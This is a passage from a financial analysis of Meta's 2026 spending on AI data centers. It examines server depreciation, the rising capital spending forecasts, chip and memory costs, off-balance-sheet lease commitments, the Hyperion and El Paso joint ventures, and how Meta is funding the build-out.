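Depreciating the same assets over three years instead of 5.5 would add $12.5 billion a year to expenses for the first three years, or about 15% of Meta's annualized operating income for the first half of 2026. After that, there would be no depreciation left to charge on them.

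Meta can revise its estimate of how long the servers will last after it buys them. If it depreciated them at $15.0 billion a year for two years and then concluded that they would last only four years in total, it would have to charge the remaining $52.5 billion over the next two years, or $26.3 billion a year.

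## What did the capital spending buy, and why did the forecast keep rising?

How Meta's spending affects later profit depends on what it bought, because servers lose their value in years while land and buildings last for decades. On the July earnings call, Meta attributed the second quarter's $31.1 billion to servers, data centers and network infrastructure, but gave no amount for any of them.

Meta's forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from $115–135 billion in January to $135–145 billion in October. Most of that increase came in April, and Meta attributed it mainly to more expensive components, particularly memory chips, so a good part of the extra money bought the same equipment at a higher price.

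### How much went on servers?

Meta's annual accounts list its property by type, which gives a rough idea of how it spends. The table shows the original cost of each type of asset, before depreciation (Meta, 2026).

| Type of property, $ billion | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | 68.4 | 98.0 | 29.6 | 43% |
| Construction in progress | 26.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 34% |
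| Buildings | 47.1 | 55.6 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Improvements to leased buildings, and other equipment | 14.4 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 5% |
| Assets under finance leases | 5.4 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Land | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Total | 164.7 | 233.7 | 69.1 | 100% |

Construction in progress can include equipment waiting for installation as well as half-built data centers. Servers and network equipment therefore made up between 43% and 77% of the growth in Meta's property, depending on whether none or all of the 2025 increase in construction in progress was for them. The 60% assumed for servers in the depreciation estimate above falls in the middle of that range.

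If the same shares held in the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $13 billion to $24 billion on servers and networks. This estimate is rough because the mix may have changed since 2025. The table also understates how much new equipment arrived, because it shows increases after Meta removed old equipment from its books.

The split is much clearer for depreciation. Servers and network assets accounted for 77% of Meta's depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, or $4.38 billion of $5.68 billion, according to *Property and Equipment* (2026), a note to its quarterly accounts. A year earlier they accounted for $2.63 billion of $3.84 billion. Depreciation on everything else rose by only about $90 million, although Meta was building on a very large scale.

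At the first-quarter rate, Meta would write off the servers and network assets it owned at the end of 2025 in about 5.6 years. It would take about 16 years to write off its buildings, leased assets and other equipment. (This leaves out construction in progress and land, which doesn't depreciate.)

### What does a one-gigawatt data center contain?

Companies usually describe AI data centers by their power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. A site drawing one gigawatt (a billion watts) around the clock would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes.

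Some parts of the site can stay in use for decades: the land, the building shell, the substations and transformers that bring in electricity, and, with repairs, much of the cooling system. The servers have a much shorter life. They hold accelerators (specialized chips that do most AI calculations), ordinary processors and memory. Network equipment links the servers so that thousands can work on one task. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of everything else on the site, a gigawatt can power 500,000 of them.

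Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated on an August 2025 earnings call that a one-gigawatt site would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Later that year, analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion for the whole site. Huang was describing a site full of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia gains if its customers budget for that much. Both estimates predate most of the rise in memory prices.

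By Huang's figures, the Nvidia equipment would add about $6.4 billion a year to depreciation over a 5.5-year life. Everything else would add $0.6 billion to $1.0 billion a year if it lasted 25 years. A company that ran the site for 25 years would have to replace the chips about four times.

Meta is planning around this difference. Susan Li said in July that Meta wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, which means buying servers now. For 2028 and later, it is building data centers and networks first and will decide on servers when it has a better idea of what it needs. On Huang's figures, that postpones well over half of a site's cost. Meta still risks spending billions of dollars on an empty data center, but a building finished a year too early loses much less of its value than a chip bought that early.

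### Where is Meta building?

Three sites stand out for their size. The table gives the plans as Meta announced them in 2025 and 2026.

| Site | Location | Planned power | Announced cost | Status or timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | 1 gigawatt | None given in the July 2025 announcement | Due to start operating in 2026 |
| Hyperion | Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2 gigawatts by 2030, and up to 5 later | $27 billion, excluding servers | Under construction |
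| El Paso | El Paso, Texas | 1 gigawatt | Over $10 billion | In development, with a planned opening in 2028 |

Of these data centers, Meta is building Prometheus fastest. Mark Zuckerberg announced it in July 2025, and to save time Meta has put some of the computing equipment in weatherproof tents instead of waiting for permanent buildings. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned Prometheus in their opening remarks on the July 2026 earnings call, so investors didn't learn there whether it was on schedule.

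Hyperion is much larger and slower to build. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators let the local utility, Entergy, build three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply Hyperion, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. Meta's $27 billion figure dates from October 2025, when it formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to own the site. The figure covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

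In October 2025, Meta described an investment of more than $1.5 billion at a site in El Paso that could eventually reach one gigawatt. By July 2026 the figure was over $10 billion, according to Verdict (2026), which also reported that the asset manager BlackRock would own 80% of the completed project. The site is expected to support more than 4,000 construction jobs but only 300 permanent ones.

These costs look low next to Huang's $50 billion to $60 billion. Hyperion's is low because Meta left out the servers. If the $27 billion pays for 2 gigawatts, that is about $13.5 billion per gigawatt, close to the $15 billion to $25 billion that Huang's figures leave for everything Nvidia doesn't sell. El Paso's $10 billion is similar, so it probably leaves out most of the servers too. An estimate of Meta's future spending based on its announced project costs would therefore miss more than half of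 the total.

Meta reportedly has 32 data centers. Its own numbering includes unfinished sites (El Paso was number 29 when Meta announced it), and a small older site counts as much as Hyperion. Planned power is a better guide to how much computing capacity Meta will have.

### Why does Meta use several kinds of chips?

Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, but Meta is also buying from its rivals and designing its own chips. On its first-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) said it was installing more than one gigawatt of its own chips, which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. It said it was also adding a "significant amount" of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, alongside new Nvidia systems. A gigawatt measures the power the chips will draw, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of chips or a price.

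Meta made two of its largest supply deals in February 2026. Nvidia agreed to supply millions of accelerators over several years. AMD agreed to supply up to 6 gigawatts of its chips, with deliveries for the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, if Meta keeps buying and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The shares work somewhat like a discount on the chips.

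On Meta's follow-up call in July, Li said the company uses this variety of chips because its computing tasks differ a lot in how much processing, memory and networking they need. Meta wants the best chip for each task, judged by performance per watt and total cost of ownership. For instance, choosing which videos to show on Instagram involves many quick, separate predictions, while training a large AI model can use thousands of accelerators on a single job for weeks.

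Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus what it costs to run the chip over its life. Electricity is a small part of this. Huang's $35 billion, divided among 500,000 accelerators, comes to $70,000 each, including servers and network equipment. Running one at 2 kilowatts for 5.5 years uses about 96,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $5,800 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Performance per watt matters more because power is scarce. If a site can draw only one gigawatt, chips that do 20% more work per watt let Meta do 20% more work there. Getting the same increase from a bigger power supply could mean waiting years for new power lines or power plants.

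A custom chip can leave out features that Meta's software doesn't use, so it may do a particular job more cheaply than a general-purpose one. But Meta has to pay for the design before it gets any chips, and a chip designed for today's methods may work poorly for later methods. Nvidia's and AMD's chips can handle a wider range of work, and those companies spread their design costs over many customers.

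Li also said that custom chips would give Meta more leverage in its supply chain. Presumably she meant that Nvidia has to offer better terms to a customer who can go elsewhere. Custom chips give Meta much less leverage over memory suppliers, because chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta all need memory, and three companies make nearly all of it.

### Why did memory chips become so expensive?

The three companies are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. AI accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move between them very quickly. Servers also need large amounts of the ordinary memory found in personal computers.

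Both kinds of memory are made in the same factories. Micron has estimated that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon to store the same amount of data, so a manufacturer that switches production to it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it gains. New factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, prices rise much more than supply does.

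Demand did jump. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 55–60% in the first quarter. A month later it raised the forecast to 90–95%.

Meta is one of the companies pushing prices up. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites an S&P Global forecast that tech infrastructure spending would nearly double in 2026, from $404 billion to $790 billion. If Meta spends $140 billion, it will account for about 18% of the 2026 total.

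Meta doesn't publish what it pays for memory, but higher memory prices could raise its spending forecast by billions of dollars. Suppose that in January it planned to spend $75 billion on servers, 60% of the midpoint of its forecast, and that memory made up a tenth of their cost. If memory prices then doubled, the same servers would cost $7.5 billion more.

### How did the 2026 forecast change?

The forecast for 2026 was already rising before Meta put a number on it. In October 2025, Li said that Meta's computing needs had expanded meaningfully even compared with what it had expected a quarter earlier, and that capital spending would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025 (PPC Land, 2025). Spending grew by $33 billion in 2025, so her statement implied a 2026 total well above $105 billion. At that stage, the explanation was that Meta wanted more computing capacity.

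| Date of forecast | 2026 capital spending | Midpoint | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | |
| 29 April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | +$10 billion |
| 29 July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 21 October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | +$2.5 billion |

Meta raised the top of the range only in April. In its first-quarter results, Meta attributed the increase to higher component prices that year and, to a lesser extent, additional data center costs to support capacity in future years. Zuckerberg also said on the earnings call that "most" of the increase was due to component costs, "particularly memory pricing."

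If "most" means more than half, higher prices explain between $5 billion and $10 billion of the April increase, or 4% to 8% of January's midpoint. The rest was for data centers that would add capacity after 2026. Neither part of the increase was for buying more servers for 2026 than Meta had planned in January. Meta could have kept to its January budget by buying less equipment, but it decided to pay more.

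In April, Meta left its forecast for total 2026 expenses unchanged at $162 billion to $169 billion. The higher prices add little to expenses in 2026 because depreciation spreads them over several years, but they will reduce profit until about 2031 without giving Meta any more computing capacity.

In July, by contrast, Meta (2026) described the new range as "narrowed." On the follow-up call, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, asked Li whether the cause was rising costs or faster building. She named neither, and said Meta had made the range more precise because it could see three months further ahead and had less of the year left to forecast.

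The Next Web's *Meta lifts the floor on its AI spending* (2026) interpreted the same change as close to a promise that spending would not come in low. That reading is partly right. A company that had only become more certain would normally bring in both ends of its range, and in July Meta could have kept the same midpoint by forecasting $127.5 billion to $142.5 billion. Instead, it moved only the bottom, which raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion. But "promise" is too strong, because a forecast doesn't oblige Meta to spend anything, and Li said on the main call that a range of outcomes was still possible for 2026.

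In October, Meta again raised the bottom of its forecast, this time by $5 billion, and left the top at $145 billion. Capital spending in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, according to Gerut, up 80% from a year earlier but below the average of $40 billion to $47 billion a quarter that the July forecast implied for the second half. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months.

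Meta is forecasting that its capital spending will rise by at least 41% from one quarter to the next. That is a large increase, but spending rose 57% between the first and second quarters. Some of the cash may also pay for equipment that Meta had already received. If fourth-quarter spending matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $121 billion, below the bottom of every forecast since April.

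In October 2025, Meta narrowed its forecast for that year in the same way, from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, and then spent $72.2 billion, just above the top of the range. But reaching that total took a much smaller increase in spending, only 14% between the third and fourth quarters.

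## How much has Meta promised to pay in later years?

Meta's forecast for 2026 capital spending covers only the cash it expects to pay by the end of December. It has also signed contracts that require much larger payments in later years. At the end of September 2026, it had promised $355.7 billion for leases that had not yet started and $454.5 billion under other contracts that it can't cancel. The total is about four times Meta's 2025 revenue, and neither amount was part of its debt.

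Discussions of Meta's AI spending often run three different figures together.

| Figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Cash Meta paid for long-lived assets during a period | $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Leases not yet commenced | Future payments on signed leases for facilities that Meta can't use yet | $279.0 billion on 30 June 2026 |
| Non-cancelable commitments | Future payments for goods and services, such as servers and cloud capacity, that Meta has agreed to buy | $349.3 billion on 30 June 2026 |

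Each quarter's capital spending figure covers only that quarter, while the lease and commitment figures are running totals that include payments Meta won't make until the 2040s.

### Why are these promises not in capital spending or debt?

Suppose Meta signs a 20-year lease in 2026 on a data center that a developer will finish in 2028. Meta can't use the building for two years, so under US accounting rules it records neither an asset nor a liability. It discloses the lease only in the notes to its accounts. When the developer hands over the building, Meta adds a lease liability to its balance sheet.

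That liability will be smaller than the amount in the notes because a balance sheet gives less weight to later payments. The notes list undiscounted payments, as BTW Media (2026) points out, so a dollar due in 2046 counts as much there as one due next year. In July 2026, for example, Meta signed about $68 billion of data center leases that run for 18 to 20 years. Spread evenly over 20 years, the rent would be $3.4 billion a year. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the liability would be about $42 billion when the leases start.

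Purchase contracts work in a similar way. Meta may have agreed to buy servers or cloud capacity, but it doesn't owe the supplier for them until it receives the servers or uses the capacity.

| Type of promise | When it reaches the balance sheet | How the payments affect free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Operating lease | When Meta can use the facility | Rent lowers operating cash flow |
| Finance lease | When Meta can use the facility | Principal counts as capital spending, and interest lowers operating cash flow |
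| Order for servers or other equipment | When the supplier delivers | The price counts as capital spending |
| Cloud contract | As Meta uses the capacity | Fees lower operating cash flow |

All of these payments eventually reduce free cash flow. Leasing a data center instead of building it mostly spreads the cost over more years.

Meta had $28.0 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet on 31 March 2026, according to its Form 10-Q for the first quarter. Its commitments under leases that had not yet started were more than six times as large, before discounting.

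### How fast have the promises grown?

On 31 March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments. By 30 June, these had risen to $278.99 billion and $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026), which took the figures from the quarterly report Meta filed on 30 July. BTW Media gives the same figures.

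The September figures come from two accounts of Meta's third-quarter filing. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports both totals and the amount due in 2027. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the commitments as $454.52 billion.

| $ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
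|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Non-cancelable commitments | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Part of the commitments due in 2027 | 47.7 | 81.7 | 121.4 |

In the second quarter, leases that had not yet started grew 53% and commitments grew 47%. Meta probably signed more than these increases, because a lease drops out of the total when it starts and a commitment drops out when Meta pays it. The $68 billion of leases from July accounts for most of the $76.7 billion increase in the third quarter.

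The leases in the June total start between the second half of 2026 and 2036, and they run from just over one year to 30 years. Most are for data centers, network infrastructure, and colocation, which means renting space in someone else's data center. The July leases start in 2027 and 2028. By September, the total also included leases on energy facilities.

The yearly cost of the leases depends on how long they run, and Meta's totals don't include their average length. The $355.7 billion would come to about $24 billion a year if the leases averaged 15 years, or about $18 billion if they averaged 20. Meta wouldn't pay the full yearly amount until all of the leases had started, and some of the shorter ones would have ended by then.

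The other commitments come due much sooner. At the end of June, Meta had $53.5 billion due in the rest of 2026 and $81.7 billion due in 2027, so 39% of the total was due within 18 months. Three months later, the amount due in 2027 had risen to $121.4 billion, about two and a half times the March figure.

By September 2026, Meta had committed to $121.4 billion of spending in 2027. Its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $128 billion a year. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because operating cash flow is calculated after subtracting cloud fees but before subtracting payments for servers. Still, with so much spending already fixed, Meta couldn't cut back as quickly as it did after 2022 if advertising weakened in 2027.

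### Is it fair to add the totals together?

News reports put Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion in October. That figure appears to have three parts:

$355.7 billion of leases + $454.5 billion of commitments + $14.7 billion of conditional cloud purchases = $824.9 billion

The same reports gave a July figure of about $700 billion. The June leases and commitments, the leases Meta signed in July and the conditional cloud purchases add up to $711 billion, so the July figure probably covered all of these.

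Adding the leases and commitments gives a reasonable rough measure of what Meta has signed. Meta reports them separately, so the same contract shouldn't be in both. BTW Media objects to adding the July leases to the June total because the figures have different dates and other leases may have changed in between. That is a fair objection to treating the sum as an exact balance, but the estimate was close. The sum was $347 billion, and the September total was $355.7 billion.

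Some of the commitments are orders for servers and construction, and Meta's forecast for capital spending already includes whatever the company expects to pay for those in 2026. Adding the commitments to the forecast would count that spending twice.

Calling the whole $825 billion debt would also be misleading. If Meta orders servers for delivery next spring and pays when they arrive, nobody has lent it any money. A 20-year lease on a building is much more like a loan, because someone else pays for the building first and Meta repays them through rent. 金融界 quotes the strategist Larry McDonald as saying that Meta's off-balance-sheet financing had grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion. The larger number is close to the June total for leases and commitments, $628 billion, but "financing" is a poor description of much of that total.

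The total also leaves out some possible payments. Meta gives no total for its three- to 25-year agreements to buy renewable energy because they set no minimum volume. The accounting rules also generally exclude rent for periods when Meta could choose to leave, unless it is reasonably certain to stay. This rent exclusion matters a great deal for Meta's joint ventures with investment firms.

### Who rents cloud capacity to Meta?

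When Meta describes what its non-cancelable commitments are mostly for, it lists cloud capacity first, but it doesn't give a separate total for it or name the suppliers. CoreWeave and Nebius, two young companies that rent out data centers full of Nvidia chips, have announced their deals with Meta, and the press has reported one with Google.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2025 | Reportedly over $10 billion | Six years |
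| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion | Through 2031 |
| Nebius | November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | Five years |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | About $21 billion | Through 2032 |

These deals total about $75 billion, less than a quarter of Meta's commitments at the end of June. The rest includes servers, data centers and Reality Labs hardware, and probably some cloud deals that neither side has announced.

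Two entries in Meta's accounts seem to match deals in the table. Meta reported taking on about $24 billion of new infrastructure commitments in April, and the second CoreWeave contract probably makes up most of that. The conditional $14.7 billion looks like the optional part of the March deal with Nebius. Nebius can sell that capacity to other customers, and Meta must buy what is left. Meta's promise helps a supplier like Nebius borrow money to build, because the supplier has a buyer even if no other customer wants the capacity.

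Meta has also had to set aside cash for one multi-year purchase agreement with a supplier it didn't name. On 31 March, it held $5.0 billion in money market funds that it couldn't use for general purposes until it met its obligations under the agreement.

On the July follow-up call, Li justified these deals as the fastest way to add capacity in 2026 and 2027. She expects Meta's own data centers to give it more efficiency and control in the long term, so the rented capacity is partly a stopgap until they open.

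The payment dates support her account. In March, Meta had $42.3 billion of commitments due in the remaining nine months of 2026. In June it had $53.5 billion due in the remaining six, so it must have signed a lot of contracts for almost immediate delivery.

But Meta's contracts last much longer than the shortage Li described. Its contracts with CoreWeave run into the early 2030s, when Meta expects to have far more capacity of its own. Suppliers want long contracts because they borrow to buy the chips and need several years of income to repay the loans. Meta gets capacity quickly, and in exchange it takes on much of the risk that the same capacity will be cheap in 2030.

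### How does the Hyperion venture work?

Meta has started projects at two of its largest sites, sold most of each project to investors and agreed to rent it back. The larger is Hyperion, in Louisiana.

In October 2025, Meta moved the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of it, and Meta owns 20%. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta manages the construction.

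Bonds provide most of the money for the $27 billion project. Beignet Investor, the company that holds Blue Owl's share, sold about $27 billion of them at an interest rate of about 6.6%. They mature in 2049, and the investment firm PIMCO was the largest buyer. The bonds are not on Meta's balance sheet because Beignet is the borrower, but the investors rely heavily on Meta's rent to get their money back.

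Meta will rent the whole campus under operating leases once construction is complete. The first term is four years, with options to extend.

Meta's announcement didn't give the rent, but the bonds allow a rough estimate. Repaying $27 billion over 20 years at 6.6% takes about $2.5 billion a year. The rent is probably higher, since the owners also want a return on their investment. On this estimate, Meta would pay at least $10 billion over the first four years and about $50 billion if it stayed for 20. If Meta isn't reasonably certain to extend, its total for leases that haven't started includes only the first four years.

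A four-year lease would normally be weak support for a 24-year bond, because if Meta left after four years, the owners would still owe most of their debt and would be left with a huge, specialized building in rural Louisiana. So Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta leaves, Meta must make up some or all of the difference. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and the contract caps the payment.

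### What would Meta owe if it left early?

Take a smaller, hypothetical campus. Meta pays $1 billion a year in rent and leaves after the first four years. It has guaranteed that the campus will be worth $8 billion at that point, and the contract caps its payment at $6 billion. What Meta owes depends on the market value of the campus:

Guarantee payment = $8 billion − market value, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $6 billion

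| Market value when Meta leaves | Guarantee payment | Rent already paid | Total cost to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | Nothing | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 billion | $6 billion (the shortfall is $7 billion) | $4 billion | $10 billion |

If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay another $16 billion. Leaving would cost $10 billion less even in the worst case, so the option to leave has financial value.

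Meta is most likely to leave when it has more computing capacity than it needs, and other AI companies may well have too much at the same time. Few of them would then want to rent a giant data center, so its market value would be low and Meta's guarantee payment would be large. Meta would also lose money on its 20% stake and would have to move or write off the servers, which it buys separately.

Leaving would cost Meta much less if its own needs had changed while the rest of the industry was still short of space, for example because its models had become more efficient or it had built too much in Louisiana. Another company could then take over the campus at a good price, and Meta might owe nothing. The four-year option therefore protects Meta well against its own forecasting mistakes, but much less well against a slump across the industry.

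Li said in July that the value of the guarantee, which she called a "backstop," goes down over time. Meta could still owe more later, because buildings and equipment also lose value. Suppose that over eight years the guaranteed value of the hypothetical campus falls from $8 billion to $6 billion, while its market value falls from $9 billion to $3 billion. Meta's payment for leaving would rise from nothing to $3 billion.

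### How does the El Paso venture compare?

On 28 July 2026, the day before its second-quarter results, Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock for its El Paso data center. Meta agreed to contribute land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock about $4.9 billion in cash. The venture would then pay Meta about $1 billion. That would leave Meta with about $1.3 billion of the remaining $6.2 billion, or roughly the 20% it is meant to own.

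| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owner | Blue Owl funds, 80% | BlackRock funds, 80% |
| Partner's first cash contribution | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Cash paid to Meta at the start | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Borrowing | About $27 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Lease | Four years, with options to extend | Four years, with four options to extend, up to 20 years in total |
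| Residual value guarantee | Capped, for the first 16 years | Threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time |

In both deals, Meta keeps a fifth of the site, investors borrow most of the money, and Meta can decide every four years whether to stay.

The $13 billion threshold is the starting point for calculating a shortfall, not an estimate of what Meta will pay. If the threshold were still $13 billion when Meta left and the campus were worth $9 billion, the shortfall would be $4 billion. The threshold is slightly higher than the $12.5 billion borrowed, which suggests that the guarantee is meant mainly to protect the lenders. Without it, they would probably have asked for a longer lease or a higher interest rate.

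### Is Meta hiding debt or buying flexibility?

On the July follow-up call, Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li how investors should think about these "off-balance sheet obligations." She replied that the partnerships let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years, and referred him to Meta's quarterly filing for details of the guarantee.

Critics focus on the accounting. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, listed Hyperion as a "key audit matter" in Meta's 2025 annual report, and describes this as a warning. That is a bit strong, because auditors use the label for judgments that were especially difficult to check. It doesn't mean that they disagreed with the company, but it does show that the decision to leave Hyperion off the balance sheet wasn't routine.

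Under US rules, a company must usually put a venture like this on its own balance sheet if it both directs the activities that most affect the venture's financial results and could gain or lose significantly from them. Meta could lose a lot through its stake and guarantee. The harder judgment is whether it directs those activities. Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, but GMT8 Press points out that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta concluded that it didn't have to include the venture on its balance sheet.

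The accounting also depends on two judgments that are hard to reconcile. Meta can count only four years of rent if it isn't reasonably certain to stay longer, and it can leave the guarantee out of its lease liability if it probably won't have to pay it. Both can be true only if Meta might well leave and the campus would still hold its value when it did. If the campus is likely to lose value once Meta leaves, Meta has a strong reason to stay, and four years looks too short.

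If Meta added the borrowing for both ventures to its own debt, the total at the end of June would rise 47%, from $83.7 billion to about $123 billion. Given its profits, Meta could probably still carry that much debt.

The ventures also make free cash flow look better. Investors pay for most of the construction, so Meta's capital spending doesn't include it, and Meta will pay for it later through rent. If Meta had kept Hyperion and spent $20 billion on it evenly over four years, its capital spending would have been $1.25 billion higher each quarter, and free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about −$470 million instead of $784 million.

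Beignet's interest rate was roughly a percentage point higher than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds at the time. On $27 billion, that adds about $270 million a year, and Meta probably pays most of it through the rent. That seems a reasonable price for being able to leave a $27 billion site, given how little anyone knows about demand for AI computing in the 2030s, but it would be a high price for a tidier balance sheet alone. Meta gets both, so we can't tell from the deals which one it cared about more.

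But Li's argument covers only a small part of what Meta has promised. The $68 billion of leases from July run for 18 to 20 years, and Meta can't cancel the $454.5 billion of other commitments. 张 argues in *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高* that Meta is more exposed to overbuilding than Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon, because they can rent spare capacity to their cloud customers, which Meta generally doesn't do.

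## Where does the money come from now?

Meta still pays for its servers and data centers mostly with the cash it makes from advertising. In the first nine months of 2026, its operating cash flow was $96.9 billion (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*), about $11 billion more than its capital spending.

But the $11 billion also had to cover dividends, tax on employees' shares and other payments. Meta also expects to spend much more. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 it added $55 billion of debt and stopped buying back shares. In the autumn of 2026 it began selling stock.

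### What came in and what went out?

The table, taken from Meta's cash flow statement, shows every source and use of cash in the second quarter. A minus sign means cash went out.

| Second quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 8,549 | 784 |
| New long-term debt | 0 | 24,910 |
| Marketable securities, sales minus purchases | 6,527 | −17,755 |
| Share repurchases | −10,167 | 0 |
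| Tax on employees' shares | −4,110 | −4,281 |
| Dividends | −1,327 | −1,353 |
| Stakes in private companies | −15,114 | −1,126 |
| Everything else | −601 | −3,010 |
| Change in cash, including restricted cash | −16,243 | −1,831 |

In the 2025 quarter, Meta spent far more than its free cash flow and drew on savings to cover the difference. Most of the money went to share repurchases and stakes in private companies, both of which Meta could have postponed. A year later, Meta borrowed money even though it had stopped repurchasing shares and nearly stopped buying stakes in private companies.

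Most of the borrowed money was still in Meta's accounts at the end of June. Apart from its dealings in marketable securities, Meta paid out about $9.0 billion more than its free cash flow. The other $15.9 billion, or 64% of the new debt, went into savings: Meta's securities grew by $17.8 billion and its cash shrank by $1.8 billion. (Money is interchangeable, so nobody can say which dollars paid for what.)

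Borrowing early has a cost, because a company usually pays more interest on its bonds than it earns on the safe securities it holds until it spends the money. If the gap is one percentage point, holding $15.9 billion costs Meta about $160 million a year. That seems a small cost for a company with $53.5 billion of non-cancelable commitments due in the second half of 2026.

### How much has Meta borrowed?

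Meta sold its first bonds in 2022, and its debt then grew slowly until the autumn of 2025.

| $ billion | 30 June 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | 47.1 | 81.6 | 90.3 |
| Long-term debt | 28.8 | 58.7 | 83.7 |
| Cash and securities minus debt | 18.2 | 22.8 | 6.6 |
| Restricted cash, not included above | 1.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

A bond sale doesn't by itself change the third row, because it adds the same amount to savings and to debt. So Meta could borrow $30 billion in late 2025 and still end the year with a bigger cushion than it had in June.

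The cushion then shrank by $16.3 billion in six months, mostly because of how Meta classifies its cash. Restricted cash, which Meta has set aside for particular obligations, grew by $10.6 billion over the same period. Meta still owns that money, but it no longer counts toward the $90.3 billion.

The comparison also leaves out leases. Meta had $28.7 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet at the end of June. If you count those as debt, it already owed about $22 billion more than it held in unrestricted savings.

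The $30 billion bond sale took place in October 2025. The bonds have six maturities, from 2030 to 2065, and pay interest rates from 4.2% on the shortest to 5.75% on the longest. At the time, the rating agency Moody's rated Meta Aa3 and S&P rated it AA−. Both are the fourth-highest grade on their scales, well within investment grade.

Meta borrowed another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its July results give the proceeds but not the maturities or interest rates. If Meta pays about 5% on all its debt, interest comes to roughly $4.2 billion a year, or 5% of operating income at the first half's pace. Meta can easily afford that, but it reduces free cash flow.

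Meta will have to pay its legal bills from the same savings it is using for data centers. Gerut reports that Meta's settlement with the state attorneys general will cost about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. On 21 October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

### Why did Meta stop buying back shares?

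Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, it had gone four straight quarters without a buyback, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

Meta's July results show that it halted buybacks, but not why. Gerut attributes the halt to Meta wanting the cash for AI, and the figures are consistent with that. Spending $22.9 billion on buybacks again in the first half of 2026 would have used all of the period's $13.2 billion of free cash flow and required almost $10 billion more.

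The halt in share repurchases had no effect on the 91% fall in free cash flow, which excludes repurchases. But Meta gave employees $21 billion of share-based pay in the first nine months of 2026, and it no longer buys back shares to offset the resulting dilution.

Meta has kept its dividend, declaring $0.525 a share for the second quarter (Meta, 2026). A full year of dividends costs about $5.4 billion, much less than the $26.3 billion Meta spent on buybacks in 2025.

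### How much do the job cuts and Reality Labs save?

Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs in May 2026, about a tenth of its workforce. It gave no reason for the cuts and no expected savings in its July results, so any figure for the savings is an estimate.

If each of those jobs cost $400,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, cutting them would save Meta $3.2 billion a year, enough to recover the $1.18 billion of severance in under five months. Even at twice that cost per job, the annual saving would be $6.4 billion, less than 5% of the capital spending Meta forecasts for 2026.

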